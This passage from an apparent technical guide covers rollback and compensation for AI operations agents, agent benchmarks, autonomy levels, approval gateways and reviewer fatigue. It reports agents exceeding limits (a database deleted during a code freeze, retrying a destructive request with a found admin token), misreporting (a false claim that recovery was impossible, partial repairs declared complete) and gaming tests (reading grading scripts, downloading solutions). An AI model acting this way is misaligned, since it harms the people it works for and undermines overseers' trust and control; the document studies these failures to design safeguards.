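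A company can get much of the protection more simply by having ordinary software, instead of the model, create the payment key from facts that a restore does not change, such as "refund for booking 1234". The payment company will then stop a second refund for that booking even if the agent has no record of the first, but it will also stop a second refund that the guest is owed. Each duplicate payment looks normal on its own, so someone has to compare the payment records with the times of restores to find duplicates that have already happened.

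### Compensating in the wrong order, or only partly

Some jobs consist of many steps in different companies' systems, and each step takes effect as soon as it runs. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for undoing such jobs and called it a saga. Each step *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ has a matching compensation *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the software runs the compensations in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ₋₁ to *C*₁.

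*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of AI agents. In its example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the agents cancel the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin.

The order in which steps are undone matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent on the hotel site creates a booking and then charges the guest, and the payment reference is stored in the booking record. If the software deletes the booking before it issues the refund, it loses the reference it needs, and the guest has paid for a booking that no longer exists. When several agents work at once, the time of each step is not enough to determine the right order, so SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which.

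A compensation can fail as well. The Berlin hotel may refuse a late cancellation, which leaves the traveller with a room and no flight. Even when the compensation succeeds, others can see the saga's intermediate states, so the hotel may turn away another guest a minute before the software releases the last room.

Chang and Geng's tests provide little evidence about such failures because they used planning problems, where cancelling an entry in a schedule has no consequences, unlike cancelling a real booking. One of the four problems was to rearrange a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a delayed flight. Claude 3.7 on its own produced a schedule that left the oven unattended and broke three other conditions. SagaLLM adds separate checking agents to catch such mistakes.

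*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles rollback instead of the agent. The software logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it uses the log to run a compensating action for each completed step, in reverse order. Developers can specify which tool reverses another, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`. Otherwise a model has to work it out. The software then tells the agent what it has undone.

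The researchers wrote three problems with failures that the instructions did not mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the stronger GPT-5.4.

| Problem | Agent alone | Agent with instructions for recovery | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down briefly | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
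| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

With the weaker model, RAC did better than the other methods. It was also much faster than SagaLLM, taking 18 seconds on the first problem compared with 532. With GPT-5.4, giving the agent instructions for recovery worked as well as RAC on all three problems. Every method failed with GPT-5.4 on the flight problem, the only one designed to force the agent to undo bookings that had already succeeded. Three runs are too few to support firm conclusions. The published SagaLLM code did not run, so SagaLLM's results depend on repairs by Perera and colleagues.

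RAC also did well on simulated customer service, with 97% to 100% success for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. SagaLLM scored about the same, but handing the customer to a person also counted as success if nothing was left half done. On the telecoms tasks, RAC finished 99% of the jobs and SagaLLM only 2%.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because an error would block harmless actions such as printing text, which can't be undone. The default is dangerous because an email to every guest has no compensation either. A company could use its reversibility classes to let the software skip only tools it has rated as having no effect. In the published algorithm, the rollback also stops at the first compensation that fails, so the agent's earlier actions stay in place until someone deals with them.

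Too much compensation is another risk. With its limits removed, SagaLLM replanned ten times on the problem with permanent breakdowns, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before giving up. A limit on the number of compensations would catch this early. An incomplete rollback appears in the log as a finished step without a finished compensation. The software can safely retry the compensation if the request carries a fixed key. Otherwise, it should give a person a list of what still has to be undone.

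### Believing the agent about what is possible

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which makes tools for building and running applications, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so the agent should not have changed anything.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent answered that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback feature covers "any database changes", so the agent's answer contradicted the description of its own product.

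Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent checked. A language model can write a confident sentence about backups without checking them, and a reader can't tell from the sentence whether it did. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the data by hand or let the agent overwrite what was left.

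The opposite mistake, wrongly believing that a deletion can be undone, would be worse because it gives an agent less reason to hesitate before deleting. The sign of either mistake is a claim about recovery that the agent hasn't checked with a tool call. The remedy is to get the list of saved copies directly from the storage system and restore one into a separate database, where a failed attempt does no harm. No agent should write to the damaged system until that is done.

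Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode for the agent.

### When to use something other than a full rollback

A full rollback is still the best choice when a fault appears right after a change, nothing important has been released since, and the data format hasn't changed. In other cases, one of three alternatives may be better.

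A feature flag is a setting that switches part of a program on or off without a new deployment. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want teams to rely heavily on flags, because switching one off disables the faulty part at once and leaves every other change in place. If the broken booking form on the hotel site has a flag, the team can switch off the form and keep the patched PHP. But someone has to build the flag before the fault occurs, and switching off the form does not repair data it has already damaged. Flags also accumulate, and ten of them allow 1,024 combinations, most of which nobody will ever test. Knight's failure is a good reason to delete old flags along with the code they control, and never to reuse a flag.

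Fix-forward means repairing the new version instead of restoring the old one. It makes sense when the team knows the cause of the failure and the old version has a security hole or cannot read the current data. Users remain affected while the team writes and tests the repair, and a wrong diagnosis wastes that time. If an agent writes the repair, Papapanagiotou and colleagues want a strictly separate agent to write the tests, so that the same misunderstanding does not affect both the repair and the tests. They present automatic fix-forward as a plan and give no results for it.

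In a partial rollback, the team returns one service to an earlier release, or removes one change, and leaves the rest alone. This suits a fault clearly confined to one service, but it can create a combination of versions that has never run before. If `profile` stays on release 41 and sends guests' names in the new format, `reservation` on release 40 may not be able to read them. Later changes may also depend on the one the team wants to remove. The team therefore needs to test the services together, and preferably try the rollback on a small share of real traffic first.

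A team can also use these methods in sequence, for example by switching off the faulty part within seconds to stop the harm and then spending an hour on the permanent repair.

### A checklist before an automated rollback

Software should go ahead without a person only if the answer to every question is yes:

1. Does the storage system list the saved copy, and has the team restored one like it before?
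2. Are the fields that the agent changed still as the agent left them?
3. Can the company do without every other change that the rollback would remove, and is the old version free of known critical flaws?
4. Can the old version read the current data, and do the current settings still mean the same thing to it?
5. Does the log account for every payment, message and approval since the saved state, with a safeguard against repeating each one?
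6. Does every step that needs a compensation have one, in the right order and with a limit on retries?
7. Can the rollback start on one copy of the service before it reaches the rest?
8. Will a test afterwards show both that the fault is gone and that later work is still there?

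## Testing agents and deciding what they may do alone

Before a company lets an agent repair the hotel cluster without asking, it needs to know how the agent behaves over hundreds of incidents, including how often it makes them worse. Public tests are the easiest evidence to get, but they use other people's systems, so the company also needs results from tests on its own past incidents.

### AIOpsLab and ITBench

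Two tests from early 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, work similarly. A program installs a demonstration application on a Kubernetes cluster, sends it artificial traffic and introduces a fault. The agent gets tools for inspecting and changing the cluster, and another program scores the result.

According to the comparison of tests in *Incident-Arena*, AIOpsLab has 48 problems and counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards. *AIOpsLab* (2025) criticises older operations tools for addressing isolated tasks. Clark and colleagues similarly criticise AIOpsLab for scoring detection, localization, root-cause analysis and mitigation separately. In a real incident, what an engineer learns or changes at one stage affects the next.

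*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) bases its 42 operations scenarios on incidents in IBM's online products. The faults include a wrong image, a memory limit that is too low and a cache that grows until it exhausts the memory. A repair counts as successful if the alert clears. The researchers ran each scenario ten times, and their agent, using GPT-4o, succeeded in 11.4% of runs overall and in none of the runs on hard scenarios. It repaired one scenario in six runs out of ten, another in five and a third in two, so a single run of each would not have shown how reliably the agent could repair it.

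Those figures are now out of date. When Clark and colleagues moved 34 problems from the two collections into their own test, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83.3%. Scores are lower on ITBench-AA, a 2026 version that tests only diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% and GPT-5.5 had 46%, according to the project's Hugging Face page. Both models are older than the best available in December 2026.

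An agent can also pass some of the original problems without repairing anything, as STRATUS did on ITBench by restarting pods. In both collections, the program that injects the fault runs in a pod that an agent can find and switch off.

### Newer tests that count damage

Three tests from the second half of 2026 are stricter. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a repair survives a restart and whether the agent cleaned up afterwards. Tian and colleagues let faults overlap and record how many of an agent's actions fall outside the affected services. *Incident-Arena* fails any agent that changes a setting outside its task.

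| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfraBench | 12 repairs and installations | Every check passes | 77.8% of attempts (Claude Fable 5) |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | The agent repairs the fault before the test software removes it, 4 to 12 minutes after it began | 2.4% of faults (fixed rules, no language model) |
| *Incident-Arena* | 20 repairs | The service recovers under traffic, the repair lasts and nothing off limits has changed | 64.3% of trials (GPT-6 Astra) |

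In InfraBench, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted and 38.9% of those on cleaning up. The last figure comes from only two tasks.

The low result in SRE-Marathon partly reflects its pace. About six faults were active at a time, and the software started each agent every two minutes and stopped it after 110 seconds. At this pace, one simple agent handled none of the faults from start to finish, compared with 16.7% in shorter runs with five faults each. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not be the only reason for the difference.

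*Incident-Arena* covers 3,000 trials with ten models. In 55% of them, the agent took every step of the reference repair, yet 41% of those trials still failed. Some agents stopped before the service had recovered, and some did not remove duplicate records that the fault had created. Others spoiled the repair with later changes, such as raising a limit on database connections too far. Agents that made no further changes after the repair passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that kept making changes.

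Few of these tests measure how well people do the same tasks. *Incident-Arena* cites one exception, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

Some agents also look for the answers to the tests they are given. Gao and colleagues found one agent that ran the grading script and another that downloaded the published solution twice. Tests based on a company's own unpublished incidents are harder to cheat on.

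### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose two agents each repair 90 of 100 test incidents. The first leaves the other ten as it found them, while the second deletes a database in one of them. Their success rates are identical, but only the first is a candidate for acting alone. An operator therefore needs at least four other counts:

| Measure | How to count it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
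| Harmful actions | Compare everything that changed with what the task allowed | In *Incident-Arena*, agents changed a forbidden setting in 448 of 1,948 failed trials |
| Failed undos | Run the undo after each test repair, then check both the restored state and any later work by others | None of the tests above reports this |
| False reports of success | Check the service independently whenever an agent reports that it has finished | In *Incident-Arena*, agents declared 549 of 595 partial repairs complete |
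| Conflicts between agents | Run two agents on overlapping tasks and compare the result with running them one after the other | The tests above do not measure this; the experiment with the canary release did |

*Beyond Task Completion* (2025) adds that an agent can appear to perform well while breaking a policy or skipping a check. For example, an agent might restart `reservation` without asking the payments engineer when, by luck, no charges are in progress. The outcome is good, but the company should count the run as a failure.

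A company that tests agents only with careful instructions will miss the mistakes they make when instructions are vague. For example, "clean up the old deployments" leaves the agent to guess which ones are old. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) measures how often agents given vague instructions act on the wrong target or do more than the user intended. According to *Incident-Arena*, they did so in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

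A risk rate also depends on whether it is calculated per command or per trial. Gao and colleagues' review flagged 27 of 16,511 commands (0.16%) as risky, but these came from 16 of 515 trials (3.1%). The rate per trial is more useful to an operator because one bad command can cause an outage. Most of the flagged commands tried to inspect the grading system. Only five were destructive or bypassed a safeguard, for example by deleting a live copy of a database's data.

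### Google's labelled incidents

Google builds its tests from its own incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a program called IRM Analyzer that extracts the responders' actions, tools and hypotheses from chat messages, incident notes and typed commands, and arranges them in a timeline. The timeline might show, for example, that an engineer moved traffic away from one group of machines and then restarted a program.

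Google sorts the resulting labels into three grades:

- **Bronze:** A program assigns the label using rules of thumb.
- **Silver:** A program assigns the label, and Google measures its reliability against gold labels and requires a minimum quality.
- **Gold:** A human expert confirms the label.

Wrong labels distort the score. If 10% of the bronze labels name the wrong repair, an agent that is always right will score only 90%. Google therefore has experts review a sample drawn from different kinds of incident and uses their labels to correct the estimates.

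As soon as an engineer declares the harm stopped, the software suggests which action ended the incident, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Collecting gold labels this way takes less work, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is only nearly right, and the mistake then becomes a gold label.

Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, while an ordinary program checks that the proposed repair exactly matches the known correct one. If the right repair on the hotel cluster was to return `reservation` to `hotel:40`, the answer "roll back" would fail because it doesn't name the service or the version.

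Requiring an agent's proposed repair to match the recorded one exactly prevents a vague answer from earning credit, but it also rejects a different repair that would have worked, such as switching off a feature flag. The comparison also cannot reveal side effects, so the company has to carry out the repair on a test cluster to find them.

Google reports precision, the share of proposed repairs that are right, and recall, the share of incidents for which the agent proposes the right repair. Suppose an agent proposes repairs for 40 of 100 incidents and gets 38 right. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 38%. Precision matters more than recall for an agent that acts alone, provided it promptly passes incidents to a person when it has no repair to propose.

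### The five autonomy levels

An autonomy level states which steps an agent may take without a person. Google's scale has five:

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve a repair | Carry it out | Plan and adapt a series of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
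| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

L3 applies only to specific, well-defined situations, so one agent can have different levels for different work. AI Operator, for example, works at L3 only on minor incidents and at L2 on critical operations. An execution gateway enforces the level.

Agents start at L2 and move up for a particular kind of incident after a "statistically significant" record of success against gold labels. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not say how many successes this takes.

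*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that an agent should get more authority only after tests at that level of authority show recovery and acceptable side effects. This rule is sensible because results at L2 can make an agent look safer than it is. If an engineer rejects five dangerous proposals out of 300 at L2, no harm occurs, but at L3 the agent would have carried out all five, so the company should count them as harmful actions. It can then try L3 on a test cluster, and later on one easily reversed action in production, such as adding a copy of `reservation`.

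### How many trials are enough

A clean record can come from a short test as easily as from a safe agent. Let *p* be the true chance that an agent does harm in an incident. The chance of *n* independent trials without any harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 trials without harm, the true rate of harmful actions could be as high as about 10%. After 300 the limit is about 1%, and it takes about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. A single harmful action in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%. If the hotel company's agent makes 200 repairs a month, a rate of 1% means two harmful repairs a month, and 10% means 20.

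Trials are often not independent. A company might reach 300 by running 30 past incidents ten times each, but an agent that misreads an incident once will probably misread it again. If *m* is the number of runs per incident and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, the 300 runs are worth roughly

300 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent trials. With ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 55, and the limit rises to about 5.5%. More incidents are therefore better than more repetitions.

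The limit also applies only to the agent the company tested. A new model, a new tool or a change to the instructions may alter the agent's behaviour, so the old trials become weaker evidence of how it will act. This is a good reason to repeat the tests every night, as Google does.

### Rare, large incidents

Even 300 independent trials may include no major outage. If one incident in 500 is a major outage, a random sample of 300 incidents has a 55% chance of containing none (0.998³⁰⁰). If the sample contains one, the company has only one trial of the most important kind of incident.

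Suppose 0.2% of incidents are major, and an agent does harm in 1% of ordinary incidents, at a cost of $1,000 each time, and in 10% of major ones, at a cost of $5 million each time. The expected loss per incident is about $10 from ordinary incidents (0.01 × $1,000) and $1,000 from major ones (0.002 × 0.1 × $5 million). Major incidents account for 99% of the expected loss but barely affect the agent's average score.

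Agents also do worse on unfamiliar faults. Clark and colleagues included 13 problems of kinds not found in AIOpsLab or ITBench. Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems from the older collections but only 28.2% of the new ones. STRATUS's success rate fell from 63.7% to 17.9%. In one new problem, a machine's disk returned occasional errors. Both agents blamed the application in all three of their runs and never proposed examining the disk.

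Test clusters are small, and a large outage can involve failures that they do not reproduce. It may disable the monitoring an agent relies on, or trigger several agents at once. The DynamoDB outage happened because one program was unusually delayed and another ran a clean-up at just the wrong moment, a combination that a random test would be unlikely to produce.

A company can keep its worst past incidents in the test set permanently, so that recent minor ones do not displace them, and stage new incidents on a test cluster. There will still be too few incidents to show that an agent rarely causes harm, so it is safer to set the autonomy level by the worst damage an action could do than by the agent's average score.

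### The Kiro team's triage agent

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms but leaves decisions about production to engineers. The alarms come from the service that connects users of Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, with AI models. Triage means establishing whether an alarm is real, what has failed and who is affected.

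At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm reported that answers were stopping partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with a recommended next step and links to its evidence. The engineer on duty read it and typed one sentence telling the agent what to do.

Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and its credentials for the team's AWS accounts are read-only. The credentials protect the accounts more than the high share of reads does, because at that rate an agent making 1,000 calls a day still makes 31 that are not reads. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with a single request.

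Reads are usually "safe and reversible", as Somarouthu calls them, but opening a damaged database can discard the log needed to recover it. Gao and colleagues set a task with this risk, and 13 of 18 combinations of agent and model made the mistake at least once. Copying the damaged files first would prevent it.

The Kiro agent also changes as it works. The software stores engineers' corrections and adds them to every later session. The agent also drafts new instructions for engineers to review. Storing corrections saves the team from correcting the same mistake twice, but a bad correction also reaches every later session. Somarouthu reports that the program for capturing lessons once accepted any pending text.

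### Correlation and cause

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about incident response at Anthropic, Palcuie (2026) describes models as superhuman at reading logs and traces. But they still struggle to distinguish causation from correlation, and Palcuie concludes that they cannot yet replace human judgement.

Suppose bookings on the hotel site slow down just as the processors running `reservation` become busy. Two explanations would fit the same graphs. The busy processors may be causing the delay, in which case adding copies of the service will help. Or a slow database may be making requests time out, and the retries may be keeping the processors busy, in which case adding copies would put more load on the database and slow bookings further.

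Other tests support Palcuie's point. Clark and colleagues found that every agent they tested settled on the first plausible anomaly, even when it was one of the unrelated disturbances. Some agents found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it did not fit their explanation. More investigation does not necessarily help. On ITBench-AA, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 rounds per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 rounds and scored 46%. Models that investigated too long tended to report accompanying symptoms as causes.

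A company can test whether an agent responds to the cause of an incident or only to its symptom by staging pairs of incidents that look alike at first but have different causes. On the hotel cluster, overloaded processors could cause one incident and a slow database the other. An agent that adds copies of `reservation` in both cases is responding to the symptom and should not yet make that change alone.

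## Approving, stopping and taking over from agents in live systems

Tests cannot reveal every mistake an agent will make in production, so a company also needs ways to refuse a bad change, stop an agent and take over from it. Google's main control is Actus, an execution gateway that every change by an AI agent must pass through. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call Actus itself an agent, but they describe its checks as fixed rules.

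### A repair on its way through the gateway

Suppose the hotel company had Actus and ran its site on two clusters, east and west. A faulty rollout has reached only the east cluster, and an agent wants to drain it, which means sending all its traffic to the west cluster. The repair would go through these stages:

1. Actus offers the agent a list of permitted repair tools, filtered to suit the situation. The list includes draining traffic but not deleting a cluster.
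2. The agent submits its request. Actus fills in the missing details and produces an exact plan, such as moving 100% of the east cluster's traffic to the west.
3. A dry run predicts the result. Here it shows that the west cluster would go from 45% to 90% of its capacity.
4. Actus checks that the repair is for an open incident.
5. It looks for other changes in progress. If an engineer is already draining the west cluster for maintenance, draining both would take the site offline.
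6. It calculates a risk score from current conditions, such as other incidents, deployments under way and the time of day. Draining a cluster may be safe at 3 am and dangerous on the evening before a holiday.
7. If the risk is low and the agent's autonomy level allows it, Actus makes the change. If the risk is high or production looks abnormal, it lowers the level for this request and asks an engineer to approve.
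8. Actus keeps checking until the change has succeeded or failed. The agent then waits to see whether the alert clears and investigates again if it does not.

Someone also has to decide what happens if no engineer answers an approval request at stage 7. In Glean's *oncall copilot*, a guide to building an operations assistant, an unanswered request goes to someone else and is never approved automatically.

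A wrong repair can pass every check. For example, if the fault is in a database that both clusters share, draining the east cluster won't fix it and will halve the site's capacity. A dry run can also miss problems. A Kubernetes dry run shows whether the cluster would accept a new image setting, but not whether the image would start.

### Separate reasoning, rate limits and the Red Button

Google's AI Operator investigates incidents and proposes repairs, but it cannot run scripts on production itself. Papapanagiotou and colleagues separate it from Actus so that the limits on agents stay the same even when the models change quickly. Engineers can test fixed rules in advance, and an agent cannot persuade a program to make an exception. AI Operator also shows engineers its reasoning. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute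 (AISI), reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable record of what agents are doing.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a simple gateway on coding agents. The gateway denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent tried the same destructive request seven times, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gateway refused each time. With neutral instructions and no gateway, agents took a forbidden action in 4 of 60 runs. The test is small, but it shows why the refusal has to come from outside the agent.

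Google also requires rate limits, which cap how many changes an agent can make in a given time, and circuit breakers, which stop an agent after repeated failures. Malik's system uses circuit breakers too. Suppose an agent restarts one machine every 30 seconds, and each restart makes an outage worse. It would restart 20 machines in ten minutes, but only two if it were limited to one restart every five minutes. A circuit breaker could stop it after the second failure. Neither control would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because it took only one request.

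Actus has a "Red Button" for large outages. Engineers can use it to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or require all agents to get approval before acting. The last option is the mildest, but it could flood engineers with approval requests during the outage.

In the paper, Google describes this design but does not report how often Actus has stopped a harmful change, let one through or blocked a useful one.

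### Reviewing 315 requests a day

Sending risky actions to a person for approval helps only if the person notices the bad ones. Reviewing the roughly 315 daily requests estimated earlier for 200 runs would take ten and a half hours at two minutes each.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review agents' requests for approval. The company paid 1,053 testers to do programming tasks with an agent that asked permission before running commands. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. One person handling 315 requests over an eight-hour day would reach the 50th in about an hour and a quarter.

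The testers were not working on their own systems, and an engineer responsible for a live booking site would probably read the requests more carefully. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Even the testers who had seen few requests missed most of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

Reviewers on real projects also seem to become less strict. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure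 of its quality.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what fatigue could do. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action at the *ℓ*-th request is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max{0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)}

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With *C* = 50, the reviewer is perfect up to the 50th request and catches only 20% of dangerous actions from the 90th onward. Over 315 requests, this averages about 38%. Over 60 requests, it averages about 98%.

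In Turan's simulation with the same capacity, 39% of dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer. At the best setting, which sent 72% of actions, 22% of dangerous ones got through. This shows how sending a reviewer more actions can make a system less safe. However, the simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence that they do, and its reviewer, who makes no mistakes when fresh, is far better than Anthropic's testers.

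The wording of approval requests is also part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run any code in the file. A request to drain the east cluster should therefore give the command, the predicted load on the west cluster and how to reverse the change.

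### Alternatives to approving every action

An engineer can approve a whole plan instead of its separate steps. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic. They probably read the plans more closely, though some may reject a plan because they dislike its design rather than because it is dangerous. On the hotel cluster, one approval could cover setting two images and making a test booking, and the gateway would refuse anything outside that plan.

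The software also needs to record what a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. An engineer who refuses a restart of `reservation` during card payments may approve one five minutes later. The paper also warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

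People can also approve policies, which are rules that apply to every later action of a given kind. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent that took 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The share was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

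The rules did worse because 114 of the 140 people wrote were "ask" rules, which leave the decision for later. When the agent asked, people in this group approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task. The "never" rules blocked all 31 such actions they covered. Engineers may choose better than Yan's participants, but a policy saves them work only where its rules are "allow" or "never".

With sampling, agents act without waiting for approval, and a person checks some of their actions afterwards. Suppose agents take 300 actions a day, 1% are mistakes, and an engineer checks 30 at random each day. Each mistake has only a 10% chance of being in the sample, but over ten days the engineer has about a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). Sampling is therefore good for finding recurring mistakes but unlikely to prevent a rare disaster, so it suits only actions the company can undo.

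A separate agent can also review every action without tiring. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve a command. The reviewer also checks each subtask when an orchestrator delegates it, because the agent that receives it treats the orchestrator's instruction as if it came from the user. The subtask then looks authorised even if no person asked for it.

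In the experiment with paid testers, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. As another form of circuit breaker, the software stops the agent and consults the user if the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

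A reviewing model does better when it is shown what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the command there, and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the saved state. The reviewer needs the report because the same clean-up command might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Across 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. In a second test, where ordinary-looking tools hid the harmful code, Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless ones.

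Wu and colleagues switched off network access in the workspace because restoring the workspace cannot undo effects outside it. Restoring a live booking site cannot undo outside effects either, so an operations team has to rely on a dry run and, where possible, a trial on a test cluster.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. That advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% detection rate unless reviewers see far fewer requests and get more information about each one. The hotel company could forbid agents to delete databases, allow reversible changes that it has tested, and have a reviewing agent check most of the rest. Engineers would then have perhaps five plans a day to approve.

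The company can check its reviewers by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that the software will not carry out, as Anthropic did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests other warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or a reviewer who stops asking questions when the stakes rise. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

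### Agents as first responders

Tane (2026), who is building a company on the idea, argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should respond to every alert and page an engineer only when they are stuck. Teams set their alarms to avoid waking people, so they ignore weak signals, such as slightly slower responses or an unusual queue, until these become outages. An agent can investigate every signal, test several explanations at once and give an engineer the evidence on any problem it cannot solve. This is the best part of Tane's case because a tired engineer at 3 am cannot do the same.

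Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that reads every relevant alert about the company's system for building and releasing software. The agent follows written rules to decide whether to wake an engineer or wait until morning.

Tane wants an investigation to end with a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. But if agents investigate thousands of weak signals, they could produce more proposals than engineers can review properly.

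Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to repair many incidents successfully but worries about the one they cannot handle. They may try several repairs and make it worse before anyone calls a person. The engineer then has to deal with both a fault that was already too hard for the agents and the effects of their failed repairs. This means working out what the system and the agents have been doing, while the agents may still be making changes. Hochstein also doesn't expect better models to be easier to predict, since an agent can become more capable without becoming more like a human colleague.

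Hochstein predicts such an incident but does not report one. Tane's plan, however, depends on agents detecting when they are stuck, and in *Incident-Arena* they declared most of their partial repairs complete. A program outside the agent should therefore page someone, for example after a second failed repair, after 15 minutes, or when the severity score rises above its starting value. A company can still have agents investigate every alert, and can start by giving them read-only access, as Tane suggests for a two-week trial.

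Engineers also need to be able to run the system without the agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills artificially and want engineers to design the limits on agents instead. Their approach makes sense for routine repairs, but in Hochstein's scenario people face the hardest incident after months of little practice, so a company that relies on agents should rehearse taking over from them.

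### Taking over from the agents

Suppose a slow disk under the hotel's booking database is delaying bookings. At 2:10 am, agents wrongly attribute the delays to a shortage of capacity and start making changes. By 2:50, most bookings are failing and a program has paged an engineer.

The engineer first freezes all changes by agents, without waiting for proof that they caused the trouble. The agents can keep their read access and answer questions. A freeze at the gateway does not stop changes that Kubernetes has already accepted, because its controllers will finish a rollout even if the agent has stopped. The engineer has to pause any such rollout separately. Engineers also need a way to make changes if the gateway fails.

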